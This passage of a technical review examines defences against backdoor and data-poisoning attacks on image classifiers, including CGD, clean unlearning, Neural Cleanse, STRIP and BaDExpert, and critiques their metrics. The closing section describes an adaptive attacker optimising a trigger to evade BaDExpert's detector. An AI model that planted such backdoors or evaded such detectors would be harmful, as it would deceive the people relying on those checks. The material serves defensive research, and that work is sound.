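CGD gives each training sample two scores. One is the loss of the sample's label according to CLIP, which is high when the picture and label don't match. The other is the sample's loss in the suspect model after five epochs, which is low when a trigger has made the sample easy, as in ABL. CGD flags a sample as poisoned if it is in either the top 10% on the CLIP score or the bottom 10% on the model score. It treats a sample as clean if it is outside both the top 20% on the CLIP score and the bottom 20% on the model score.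 It then fine-tunes the backdoored model by lowering the loss on the clean group and raising it slightly on the flagged group, while making its predictions for flagged images closer to CLIP's.

The first score covers clean-image attacks, which ABL misses, and the second covers clean-label attacks, which CLIP can't detect because their labels are correct. Across eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and CA rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. The remaining ASR was 0.6% on CIFAR-100, 1.0% on traffic signs and 0.1% on an ImageNet subset.

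These results depend on CLIP being able to classify at least some of the task's images. Xu and colleagues (2025) tried three attacks on each of 17 datasets. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, CLIP classified only 13.4% of images correctly, and BppAttack kept an ASR of 100%. The other two attacks ended at 0.1% and 8.6%, because the suspect model's own loss made them detectable. CLIP doesn't have to be accurate, though. When noise was added until it classified only 11.6% of CIFAR-100 images correctly (chance is 1%), CGD still kept every attack's ASR at 5% or below.

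CLIP could also be backdoored. Xu and colleagues tested this with a patch trigger in CLIP, including one case with the same trigger and target as in the dataset, and the ASR stayed at or below 0.6% for both backdoors. The second score detects patches easily, so a backdoored CLIP combined with a subtler trigger is still a risk.

### What the trainer pays

None of these four methods needs the trusted clean images that clean unlearning requires, but all four need the training data and a full training run. The times in the table are multiples of ordinary training time on CIFAR-10, each measured against the baseline in the same paper.

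| Method | Trusted images | What else it needs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | None | Training data | 2.2 times ordinary training |
| DBD | None | Training data | 13 times (Zhu and colleagues) or 27 times (Xu and colleagues) |
| TR | None | Training data, a modified network | 1.3 times |
| CGD | None | Training data, CLIP | 1.2 times |
| Clean unlearning | 500 | A finished model | Under two and a half minutes in the logged run |

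Someone who downloads a finished model can use only the last of these. Someone training a model also has to consider how much accuracy a defence loses if the data turn out to be clean. Zhu and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training gave a CA of 91.19%. TR reached 90.37%, but ABL and DBD reached only about 70%, because they treat part of the data as poisoned whether or not it is. The ABL paper reports a much smaller loss on clean data, from 89.12% to 88.41%. CGD also flags clean data, because its percentile thresholds flag at least 10% of any dataset.

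The evidence also comes mostly from images. *TimeGuard* (2026) proposes a training-time defence for forecasting models and describes such defences as largely unexplored for time series.

A trainer with no trusted images could still combine the two approaches by using a method such as CGD to supply the defence data for exposure. With its default settings, CGD marks about 70% of the dataset as clean. Xu and colleagues used this subset in four removal methods that normally require trusted data. With one of them, Mode Connectivity Repair, the average ASR for BadNets and Blend was 1.4%, compared with 51.1% when the method used a trusted 5% of the data.

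They did not try clean unlearning. Gradient ascent on any triggered images left in the subset would weaken the backdoor function, though a few might do little harm if the model is as confident as the one in the logged run.

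## How can one tell whether a backdoor has been exposed?

To check whether a backdoor has been exposed, researchers use curves of clean accuracy (CA) and attack success rate (ASR), a score calculated from those curves, and pictures of the network's features.

### Curves of accuracy and attack success

The most direct check is to measure and plot CA and ASR after every pass. Li and colleagues (2024) do this for ten attacks on CIFAR-10, using all four of their exposure techniques. With clean unlearning (CUL), CA collapses while ASR stays high, as in the logged run from 2023.

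A high ASR doesn't prove that the trigger is responsible, because the model might give some of the images the target label without it. In the logged run, however, the final CA of 33.7% and ASR of 100% together prove that the trigger changed the label of at least 33.7% of the test images. None of the test images belonged to the target class, so the model gave every image it classified correctly some other label without the trigger, and it gave all of the images the target label with it.

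This guaranteed minimum shrinks as exposure proceeds. When ASR is 100% and all test images come from other classes, it equals CA. At a CA of 1%, the curves show only that the trigger changed the label of at least one image in a hundred. The trigger might also have changed the labels of the other 99, or the model might give them the target label even without it.

### The Backdoor Exposure Metric

Li and colleagues combine the two curves into the Backdoor Exposure Metric (BEM):

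$$\text{BEM}=\frac{\overline{\text{ASR}}-\overline{\text{CA}}}{\overline{\text{ASR}}}=1-\frac{\overline{\text{CA}}}{\overline{\text{ASR}}},$$

where the bars are averages over the first $t$ epochs of exposure. An unexposed model with an ASR of 100% and a CA of 92% scores $(100-92)/100=0.08$. If exposure reduces CA to 8% and leaves ASR at 100%, the score is 0.92.

The published averages, 0.07 for the unexposed models and 0.92 after CUL, are close to these examples. The table gives the scores for each attack. OnePixel changes a single pixel, Trojan adds a fixed watermark, and Smooth and Nash use triggers that are hard to see.

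| Attack | CUL | Weight perturbation (AWP) | Confusion fine-tuning (CFT) | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnePixel | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| BadNets | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Trojan | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Blend | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| SIG | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| CL | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Smooth | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Nash | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
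| Dynamic | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| WaNet | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

AWP beats CUL on OnePixel, BadNets, Nash and WaNet. CUL has the higher average mainly because AWP does badly on CL, Blend and Trojan. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 mean little, because the paper gives a single score per attack with no measure of variation between runs, and two of its tables give different scores for CUL on Smooth (0.88 and 0.86).

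The scores for pruning mostly reflect its stopping criterion, because any model with a clean accuracy of 30% and an attack success rate of at least 90% scores between 0.67 and 0.70.

Another flaw is that the formula divides by the ASR during exposure, although Li and colleagues describe BEM as relative to the original ASR. A model whose ASR has fallen to 50% and CA to 4% therefore scores 0.92, as if the backdoor were intact. Dividing by an original ASR of 100% would give 0.46.

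BEM also depends on the averaging, and the paper gives no value for $t$. In the logged run, the final model alone scores 0.66. Averaging over all thirteen passes gives a CA of about 73% and lowers the score to about 0.26, assuming that the passes missing from the earlier table have values between those of their neighbours. A method that starts slowly can therefore get a low BEM even if its final model is well exposed.

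BEM scores from different datasets aren't comparable. On the 20-class ImageNet subset, the BadNets model had an ASR of 100% and a CA of 78.53%, so its BEM was 0.21 before any exposure.

### A high score without a backdoor

BEM has a more basic weakness, which is that a model with no backdoor can score highly. This follows from BEM's definition and is not a result from the paper. Suppose a model ignores its input and always outputs the target label. On ten balanced classes, its ASR is 100% and its CA is 10%, so it scores 0.90, even though no trigger affects its output. Anyone can turn a clean classifier into such a model by adding a very large constant to the target class's score.

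This model would outscore CUL on four of the ten attacks, AWP on five, and CFT and pruning on all ten. With $K$ balanced classes, its score is $1-1/K$, which is 0.99 for 100 classes.

The highest published scores are puzzling for another reason. CUL scored 0.99 on Trojan, Nash and Dynamic, which requires a mean CA of about 1%. But Li and colleagues also claim that an exposed model gives every input the target label, which would make its CA exactly 10% on a balanced ten-class test set. For CA to be 1%, the model must have given at least 90% of the target-class images some other label.

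Both claims could be true if Li and colleagues measured CA only on images from outside the target class, as the 2023 code does. They write that they removed target-class samples from the evaluation, but it isn't clear whether they did so for CA as well as ASR. If they did, the model that ignores its input has a CA of 0% and a perfect BEM of 1.

The two properties claimed for exposed models are hard to verify together, because the more consistently a model predicts the target label, the less one can tell from its ASR whether backdoor features dominate. The raw scores may still show whether they do. In the earlier toy model with slightly overlapping features, adding the trigger after unlearning would leave the predicted label unchanged but move the margin from −2.16 to −7.2 and the probability of the target label from 90% to 99.9%.

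BEM also increases when unlearning goes further than is useful. When Li and colleagues (2023) unlearned for 15 epochs instead of 10, the pruned model's ASR was no lower, and its CA was much lower for four of five attacks. They suggest that exploding gradients had made the unlearned model collapse.

### Feature maps

In the 2023 paper, Li and colleagues also recorded the network's activations for one image with a BadNets trigger. They took these from the second residual block, a group of layers fairly early in a ResNet-18, and averaged them over all channels to map where in the image the network was most active. They made this map for the original model and after each stage of RNP (unlearning, recovery and pruning).

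After unlearning, the regions that had responded most to the object still responded, but much more weakly. The response to the trigger, in the bottom right corner, was almost unchanged. During recovery, the object's regions responded strongly again, and the response in the corner almost disappeared.

The feature maps provide evidence that doesn't depend on the predicted label. Adding a constant to one class's score could change a classifier's predictions without changing its feature maps. The maps therefore support the claim that unlearning weakened clean features inside the network more than it weakened the response to the patch.

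But a network can respond to the patch without having a backdoor. A small high-contrast grid should activate edge detectors in any image network, including one that never saw the grid in training. To show that the response belongs to the backdoor, one would need to compare the map with the same map from a clean model, or test whether removing those activations changes the label.

Averaging over channels can also hide a backdoor that uses only a few of them. In a layer with 128 channels, a single channel with an activation of 12.8 adds only 0.1 to the average. The method works best for triggers that are small patches. Li and colleagues say that nine of their twelve attacks have triggers that cover the whole image, so there is no single spot to look at.

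Whether a backdoor appears exposed also depends on the layer examined. In a second set of maps, Li and colleagues compared different combinations of unlearning and recovery at three depths. When they unlearned whole filters and then recovered individual neurons, the backdoor response faded at the fourth block but not at the second, so someone who looked only at the deeper map might conclude that the backdoor was gone.

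### What t-SNE plots can show

In their 2024 paper, Li and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the features of clean and triggered images in two dimensions after each exposure technique. With BadNets, they report that all four techniques moved the two groups further apart. The groups were harder to separate with Nash, where they overlapped heavily. CFT and AWP isolated its backdoor features poorly, while pruning increased the distance but left a few triggered images among the clean ones. They also class Dynamic as a more advanced attack, against which the techniques vary in effectiveness. They conclude that CUL separates the groups most reliably across the attacks.

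On Nash, AWP has a perfect BEM score of 1.00 and pruning has 0.62, but the description of the plots suggests that pruning gives better separation. At least one of BEM and the plots must be a poor measure of separation.

The trouble with the plots is that t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods, not distances. For each point $i$, it turns the distances $d_{ij}$ to all the other points into probabilities:

$$P_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}.$$

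It chooses the scale $\sigma_i$ so that every point has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points on a plane so that the probabilities calculated from their new positions, using a different formula, match the originals as closely as possible.

If one adds the same constant $C$ to every squared distance, the factor $\exp(-C/2\sigma_i^2)$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. The t-SNE probabilities and the plot therefore stay the same. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with almost no separation between the clusters.

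They measure separation with the silhouette score. For each point, $a$ is the average distance to the rest of its own group, $b$ is the average distance to the nearest other group, and the score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

Suppose two different images are at distance 1 if both are clean or both are triggered, and at distance 3 otherwise. The silhouette score is $(3-1)/3=0.67$. Adding 99 to each squared distance changes the distances to 10 and about 10.4 and lowers the score to 0.04. Both datasets have the same t-SNE plot, although the groups are barely separated in the second.

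Small changes to the data can also make a plot look very different. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by around 1%. The resulting plots looked completely different. In another test, a single added point hid two clusters. They point out that distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal. The last layer of a ResNet-18 is high-dimensional, with 512 features.

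*Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) proves that t-SNE recovers well-separated clusters. The proof assumes that all points in a cluster are strongly linked as neighbours, which isn't true of points at opposite ends of a long, curved cluster. *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives examples of data with clear clusters that t-SNE fails to show even after careful tuning. The overlap in the Nash plots may therefore come from t-SNE and not from the features.

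A plot with two distinct groups is some evidence that the nearest neighbours of triggered images are mostly other triggered images. It can't show how far apart the groups are, or that unlearning increased the distance. A separate group of triggered images also isn't by itself a sign of exposure, since Huang and colleagues found one for BadNets after ordinary training.

Calculating the silhouette score on the original features, before and after exposure, would test Li and colleagues' claim more directly. It would also be more reliable than comparing average distances, because gradient ascent might enlarge all the features, which would increase every distance without separating the groups any better.

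### What a defender can measure

ASR and BEM both require images with the real trigger, as do t-SNE plots that colour triggered images separately and feature maps of the trigger's effect. Researchers have these images because they carried out the attack, but a defender usually doesn't have them. Reconstructing a trigger from the exposed model doesn't fully solve this problem, because the reconstructed trigger depends on the exposure that the defender wants to check.

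A defender can see which labels the exposed model predicts for the defence data. The EBYD algorithm takes its suspected target label from these predictions, and the paper treats such a label as a sign of a backdoor. But the algorithm returns a label for every model, clean or not, because some class always has the highest score.

### The missing control

Gradient ascent might also make a clean model collapse onto one class, so interpreting a collapse requires running the same procedure on models that were never poisoned. Neither of the two papers by Li and colleagues shows exposure curves, feature plots or BEM scores for such a model.

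This gap is more serious because both papers set the target label to class 0 for all attacks in their main experiments. If CUL tended to push a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 towards class 0 even without a backdoor, it would seem to find the right label every time. Wu and Wang's clean model drifted weakly towards class 3 when they perturbed its weights, which gives some reason to doubt that CUL has this tendency, but they used a different procedure and this was only one model.

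In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue for using a never-poisoned control to measure how much clean accuracy (CA) a defence removes. Researchers usually report how much CA a backdoored model loses under a defence, but this doesn't show how much an unpoisoned model would lose. Xu and colleagues therefore apply the same defence to a "twin" trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed as the backdoored model. BackdoorBench doesn't allow a poisoning rate of zero, so each twin's training data contains up to ten poisoned images, and Xu and colleagues accept a twin only if its attack success rate (ASR) is below 5%.

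Eight defences were tested on CIFAR-10 models backdoored with BadNets, using eleven seeds. The table shows the loss of clean accuracy (CA), in percentage points, for five of the defences.

| Defence | Loss in the backdoored model | Loss in the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
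| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |

SAU and I-BAU, two defences that unlearn the backdoor, reduced the clean twin's accuracy more than the backdoored model's. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) reduced the twin's accuracy by 33.2 points. Xu and colleagues count this drop as a failure of the method on clean models rather than an ordinary loss of accuracy.

The control also showed that researchers were misreading the benchmark. For three of its sixteen attacks, including WaNet, BackdoorBench never lowers the step size during training, so the models are under-trained. Fine-tuning then improves them whether or not they have a backdoor. On the WaNet twin, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD raised CA by an average of 1.84 points. When Xu and colleagues changed only the training schedule, so that the step size fell as usual, the same defences lowered CA by 0.78 points.

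This affects CGD, the CLIP-guided defence that left models with higher average clean accuracy than undefended ones. Its paper reports a gain of 3.4 points for WaNet. When Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the released code, the never-poisoned twin gained 2.43 points, about two-thirds of the backdoored model's gain. With the corrected schedule, the twin lost 0.41 points.

This control is not new. In *SoK* (2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues identify poor reporting of behaviour under benign conditions as a gap. Xu and colleagues (2026) credit them with running a test without an attack and recommending this control.

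TARE shows how misleading results can be when they come only from backdoored models, but it measures the harm done by defences, not exposure, so it doesn't show that CUL makes clean models collapse. Xu and colleagues also say that a test of removal must require a minimum accuracy, because a defence can achieve a low ASR by destroying the model. An exposure method can likewise achieve a high BEM by destroying the model, if the damaged model always outputs the target label.

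### Telling exposure from collapse

Several measurements could distinguish the two idealised models in the table, which compares them on ten balanced classes. The first model gives the target label to any input with the trigger and labels all other inputs at random. The second gives every input the target label.

| Measurement | Trigger decides the label | Every input gets the target label |
|---|---|---|
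| ASR | 100% | 100% |
| CA | 10% | 10% |
| BEM | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Clean images from other classes that get the target label | 10% | 100% |
| Images with a decoy pattern that get the target label | about 10% | 100% |
| ASR for two triggers with different target labels | 100% and 100% | 100% and 0% |

The fourth row is the easiest to add because it requires only clean images and the known target label. Subtracting its value from the attack success rate (ASR) gives the effect of the trigger, which is 90 percentage points for the first model and zero for the second. When most clean images already get the target label, researchers can compare the raw scores with and without the trigger, as in the toy model.

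A decoy is a pattern the attacker never used, with the same size and contrast as the trigger. Testing with a decoy shows whether the model responds to the trigger itself or to any disturbance. For the last row, a researcher would plant two backdoors in one model, so that a collapse onto either target label would make the other backdoor fail.

This test wouldn't work for the all-to-all attack, a common variant that shifts every label by one. The model has to recognise a dog before it can give the label that follows "dog", so suppressing the clean function should reduce ASR as well. Li and colleagues (2023) did remove such backdoors with RNP, reducing the ASR for BadNets from 92.18% to 1.24%. They give no figures for the unlearned model before recovery, where ASR should fall along with CA.

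A collapse could still help a defender by revealing the target label, even if the trigger no longer had any measurable effect. To test this, researchers could train backdoored models with each of the ten classes as the target, along with never-poisoned twins. The collapse would reveal the target label if each backdoored model collapsed onto its own target and the twins ended up on various classes.

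A defender with only a finished model can't train its exact twin. Xu and colleagues (2026) also tried replacing the twin with an independently trained clean model of the same architecture and recipe. For fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and SAU, this changed the estimate by an average of only 0.12 to 0.68 percentage points. For defences whose results vary more between runs, such as I-BAU and ABL, the average error was 1.58 to 6.79 points. A defender could apply the same unlearning to several clean reference models and see where their predictions end up. How much this would help depends on how consistent CUL is from one clean model to the next, which isn't measured in either paper by Li and colleagues.

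## Does an exposed model make the backdoor easier to detect?

Li and colleagues (2024) report that exposure helps a defender find the target label, recover the trigger, decide whether a model has a backdoor, and pick out triggered inputs while the model is in use. In their main tests, they run two older detectors, Neural Cleanse and STRIP, on the exposed model instead of the original and leave the other settings unchanged.

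### How Neural Cleanse works

A trigger is a shortcut to the target label. It normally takes a large change to make a classifier label any picture "plane", but in a backdoored model a patch of nine pixels can be enough. Neural Cleanse looks for such shortcuts. For each class $t$, it searches for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta),\,t\big)+\lambda|m|.$$

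The first term is low when the model labels the altered images $t$. The second penalises $|m|$, the sum of the mask's entries, which steers the search toward small triggers.

The detector then checks whether one class has an unusually small mask. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), who ran Neural Cleanse in *BaDExpert* as a comparison for their own detector, flagged a class if its mask was smaller than the median and its anomaly index was above 2. The index is the distance between the class's mask size and the median, divided by a typical distance (1.48 times the median of all the distances).

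Suppose the ten searches on CIFAR-10 give mask sizes of 8, 50, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70 and 75. The median is 61 and the typical distance is 9.6. The smallest mask is 53 below the median, so its index is 5.5 and the detector flags its class. No other class has an index above 1.5.

An exposed model can reduce the ten searches to one, because its predictions already suggest a target label. This saves time but removes the nine other masks, compared with which a size of 8 was unusual.

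### Finding the target label

The table shows how often Neural Cleanse found the right target label on CIFAR-10. The first two columns of results come from the 2023 paper on RNP and the last from the 2024 paper on EBYD. DFST is an attack that changes an image's style.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse, 2023 | Neural Cleanse after unlearning, 2023 | Neural Cleanse, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 65% | 100% | 90% |
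| Trojan | 95% | 100% | 80% |
| Blend | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| CL | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| SIG | 15% | 100% | 40% |
| Dynamic | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| WaNet | 85% | 100% | 40% |
| Feature collision | 0% | 90% | – |
| DFST | 20% | 95% | – |
| Weight perturbation (as an attack) | 95% | 100% | – |
| OnePixel | – | – | 60% |
| Smooth | – | – | 10% |
| Nash | – | – | 10% |
| Average | 63.5% | 98.5% | 52% |

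In the 2024 paper, Neural Cleanse reached 100% on all ten attacks after clean unlearning (CUL). The paper reports an average of 68% for Neural Cleanse without CUL, but the ten values it lists average 52%, so exposure adds 48 percentage points rather than 32.

The best method in Li and colleagues (2023) read the backdoor label directly from the unlearned model's predictions, and it was right every time for all ten attacks. Running Neural Cleanse on the same kind of model gave a lower success rate for feature collision and DFST. Exposure therefore seems to make Neural Cleanse's search unnecessary for finding the label.

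Results for plain Neural Cleanse vary between the two papers. For WaNet, it found the target label 85% of the time in one and 40% in the other, although both used the same public code and a ResNet-18. The perfect scores after unlearning are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the target was almost always class 0.

It is also unclear what the detection rate in the 2024 paper measures. Li and colleagues define it as an AUROC, but all their values are multiples of ten, which looks more like a count of correct labels in ten runs. If so, the 10% for Smooth and Nash is what random guessing among ten labels would give. As an AUROC, 10% would mean that clean models nearly always looked more suspicious than backdoored ones.

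### Recovering the trigger

The evidence that exposure improves the recovered triggers is mainly pictures. In the 2023 paper, Neural Cleanse recovered mostly image noise from the original models for the CL, SIG and Dynamic attacks, but patterns closer to the real triggers from the unlearned models. The 2024 paper shows similar pictures for BadNets, Blend, Trojan and CL. Neither paper measures how close the recovered triggers are to the real ones.

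Li and colleagues (2023) also tested the triggers indirectly by using them to repair the models. Across ten attacks, the average attack success rate (ASR) after repair was 10.0% with plain Neural Cleanse and 5.8% with unlearning first. These averages are weak evidence of the triggers' quality, because plain Neural Cleanse had found SIG's target label in only 15% of runs, yet the repair reduced SIG's ASR to 5.62%. Either the fine-tuning caused most of that reduction, or the repair used the correct label.

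Recovering a trigger is also harder if the exposed model gives every input the target label, because an empty mask then already solves the optimisation problem. In the toy model with overlapping features, adding the trigger before unlearning lowers the loss for the target label from 2.3 to 0.13. After unlearning, clean images already get the target label with a probability of 90%, so the trigger lowers the loss only from 0.11 to almost zero. This reduction is about a twentieth of the earlier one, while the penalty on the mask is the same. A defender who wants to recover the trigger should therefore stop unlearning while the model favours the target label but doesn't yet give it to every input.

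Neural Cleanse looks for triggers that are pasted patterns, and exposing the backdoor can't change that either. When Xie and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to repair models, the attack success rate (ASR) fell to 3.9% for BadNets but was still 81.6% for WaNet, 86.5% for SIG and 90.5% for Blend. BTI-DBF's generator isn't limited to pasted patterns.

### Does a 100% detection rate mean much?

Judging a detector requires both its detection rate and its false-positive rate, the share of clean models it flags, because a program that flags every model detects 100% of backdoored ones. The 2024 paper gives no false-positive rate for Neural Cleanse on exposed models. Appendix D of the 2023 paper, which contains the label-detection results, doesn't give one either.

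The false positive rate matters because most models that people download are probably clean. Suppose one in a hundred has a backdoor, and a detector catches every backdoor but also flags 20% of clean models. Among 100 models, it would flag the backdoored one and about 20 clean ones, so about one flag in 21 would be correct.

EBYD's algorithm outputs a candidate target label for every model, so treating that label as a sign of a backdoor would give a false-positive rate of 100%. UMA, by contrast, was tested on both clean and backdoored models.

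Experiments by Xie and colleagues give a reason for caution. They took models trained only on clean data and looked for natural backdoors, which are patterns that make a model assign images to one class because of what it learned from ordinary data. On CIFAR-10, such a pattern succeeded on 99.2% of images. After they fine-tuned the clean model on wrong labels, its clean accuracy (CA) fell from 94.2% to 44.8%, but the pattern still succeeded on 95.3% of images. On German traffic signs, CA fell from 96.8% to 41.0%, and the pattern's success rate fell from 99.3% to 83.0%.

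A clean model can therefore produce the same curves as a backdoored one, with clean accuracy collapsing while a trigger keeps working. If Neural Cleanse found such a trigger in an exposed model, the defender couldn't tell from its success rate whether an attacker had planted it. Running the same search on control models that were never poisoned would show how common these triggers are.

### STRIP and the entropy of mixed images

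STRIP checks individual inputs. It overlays each input with many clean images and measures how uncertain the model's predictions are. With $N$ mixed images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ made from input $x$, the average entropy in bits is

$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(x_n)\log_2 p_k(x_n),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to class $k$. Li and colleagues (2024) use the sum instead of the average, which gives the same ranking.

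Low entropy in the model's prediction for a mixed image is the sign of a trigger. A dog image mixed with a ship image might get probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% for three classes, an entropy of 1.57 bits. If the dog image carries a trigger patch that survives the mixing, the model might give the target label 99%, and the entropy falls to 0.08 bits.

The 2024 paper contradicts itself about whether low or high entropy indicates a triggered input. It first correctly says low entropy, but then says that inputs with higher entropy on the exposed model are more likely to be triggered. Its results section returns to low entropy. An appendix by Xie and colleagues also describes STRIP as treating high-entropy inputs as triggered.

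By STRIP's reasoning, low entropy should indicate a triggered image on an exposed model too. If unlearning makes the model's predictions on clean images close to random, their entropy rises while that of triggered images stays low. Even if the model gives clean images the target label, it should do so with lower confidence. In the toy model, a clean image with a 90% probability for the target label has an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.01 bits for a triggered image with 99.9%.

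However, triggered images can have higher entropy than clean ones, instead of lower, when the trigger covers the whole image, because mixing the image with others dilutes the trigger. On the original models, STRIP's AUROC was 33.72% for Blend and 28.65% for SIG. Values below 50% mean that triggered images usually had the higher entropy. Reversing the rule would have given 71.35% for SIG, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't know when to reverse it.

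Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, CUL raised STRIP's average AUROC from 53.91% to 90.94%. Weight perturbation raised it to 89.59%, confusion fine-tuning to 87.92% and pruning to 70.49%. The paper reports no variation between runs, so the top three are too close to rank with confidence.

CUL didn't help against every attack. On Adv, another name for the CL attack, it lowered the AUROC from 97.82% to 92.93%, while weight perturbation raised it to 99.99%. The paper doesn't explain the drop. Unlearning may have made predictions on clean images more uniform, which would narrow a gap that was already wide.

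An average AUROC of 91% may still be too low for filtering inputs. If the scores of clean and triggered inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about a third of triggered inputs while rejecting 1% of clean ones. A detector with an AUROC of 99% would catch about 83% at the same rejection rate.

### Comparing a model with its exposed copy

Xie and colleagues' detector, BaDExpert, uses exposure more directly. They copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy on 2,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, each deliberately mislabeled as the next class. Fine-tuning takes one pass in batches of 128, or 16 updates, at a learning rate of 0.0001. The copy's clean accuracy falls by about 50 percentage points, while its attack success rate hardly changes. At a learning rate of 0.001, the copy loses both its normal function and the backdoor.

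Xie and colleagues call this exposed copy a "backdoor expert". An input is suspicious if the copy and the original model give it the same label. Suppose the original model labels an input "plane". If the input really is a plane, the copy has probably lost the ability to recognise it and gives another label. If the input is a dog with a trigger, the copy still responds to the trigger and also labels it "plane".

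In practice, the copy still classifies many clean images correctly, so agreement alone would cause false alarms. The detector uses the copy's confidence instead, and adds a second copy, fine-tuned for ten passes on the same images with their correct labels. This repaired copy keeps most of the clean function, but its backdoor is weaker. Let $\tilde y$ be the original model's prediction, $e$ the exposed copy's confidence in $\tilde y$, and $r$ the repaired copy's. The basic rule rejects an input when

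$$\frac{r}{e}\le\alpha.$$

For a clean image with $r=0.9$ and $e=0.1$ the ratio is 9. For a triggered image with $r=0.05$ and $e=0.95$ it is about 0.05.

Xie and colleagues justify the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If $r$ and $e$ were the true likelihoods of the label for clean and triggered inputs, no other test would catch more triggered inputs at the same false-positive rate. Neural networks don't give such exact probabilities, so the version they use is

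$$\min\left(\frac{r}{\gamma e},\ \frac{1-e}{\max(\gamma-r,\,10^{-8})}\right)\le\alpha,\qquad\gamma=0.5.$$

The second term detects triggered inputs when the repair has only partly worked. With $e=0.99$ and $r=0.4$, the first term is 0.81, which might pass, but the second is 0.1.

In the main tests, Xie and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector rejects 1% of clean inputs. A defender can choose this threshold using only the scores of clean images.

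### How well the comparison works

Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, BaDExpert reached an average AUROC of 99.0%, with a low of 96.1%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it reduced the average ASR from 97.2% to 5.1%. The highest remaining ASR was 16.3%, for Dynamic. When each rejected clean image is counted as an error, CA fell by 0.9 percentage points on the backdoored models and by a similar amount, from 94.1% to 93.1%, on a model without a backdoor.

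The table shows the AUROC for the seven attacks that appear in both papers.

| Attack | STRIP (Li and colleagues, 2024) | STRIP after CUL | STRIP (Xie and colleagues) | BaDExpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 66.47% | 98.16% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Blend | 33.72% | 89.98% | 47.1% | 99.2% |
| Trojan | 47.04% | 95.12% | 72.1% | 99.2% |
| CL (Adv) | 97.82% | 92.93% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| SIG | 28.65% | 81.29% | 40.3% | 99.8% |
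| Dynamic | 74.69% | 97.24% | 85.2% | 99.1% |
| WaNet | 54.02% | 83.36% | 49.8% | 99.7% |

BaDExpert did better than STRIP after CUL on all seven, but it had four times as much clean data, and the poisoning rates also differed. Results for plain STRIP also varied between the two papers. On BadNets, it reached 99.1% in one and 66.47% in the other. Exposure could have added at most 0.9 points to the 99.1% result.

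On traffic signs, BaDExpert's average AUROC rounded to 100.0%. On ImageNet, with about 6,000 clean images, its AUROC was at least 99.9% for every attack tested, and clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

To see how much the exposed copy contributes, Xie and colleagues replaced the repaired copy with models repaired by other methods. They then ran the detector with and without the exposed copy on all twelve attacks.

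| Method used for the repaired copy | Average AUROC without the exposed copy | With the exposed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 58.6% | 96.3% |
| MOTH | 80.5% | 96.6% |
| Neural Cleanse | 88.6% | 98.7% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 97.0% | 98.8% |

The exposed copy helps most when the repair has failed. When the repair works well, as with Neural Attention Distillation, disagreement between the original and repaired models already reveals most triggered inputs.

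BaDExpert also needs enough clean data. Against Blend, its AUROC was 99.2% with 2,000 clean images, 95.1% with 400, 91.2% with 200 and 72.9% with 100. Against BadNets, its AUROC was 99.9% even with 100 images.

During use, BaDExpert runs each input through three networks instead of one. The paper gives no running times, but STRIP makes 100 predictions per input in the same experiments, so BaDExpert should need much less computation.

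### Attackers who know about the detector

Xie and colleagues also tested attacks that try to tie the backdoor function to the clean function, or that use different triggers in training and in use. The AUROC was 97.5% or higher against three attacks designed to create such ties (TaCT, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch), and 95.5% against an all-to-all attack, where the target label depends on the true class. The exposed copy should be less useful against the all-to-all attack, so the repaired copy may account for most of that result.

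Using a fainter trigger didn't help the attacker much. Lowering the Blend trigger's opacity from 20% to 10% reduced the AUROC from 99.2% to 94.4%, but the trigger then worked on only 5.0% of images.

The hardest test was an attacker who builds their own exposed copy and optimises a new trigger against it. The attacker looks for a mask and pattern that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x^*),t)+\lambda_1 e_t(x^*)+\lambda_2|m|,$$

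where $x^*$ is the altered image and $e_t$ is the exposed copy's confidence in the target label. This is the Neural Cleanse search with one extra term, which makes the trigger work on the original model but not on the exposed copy.

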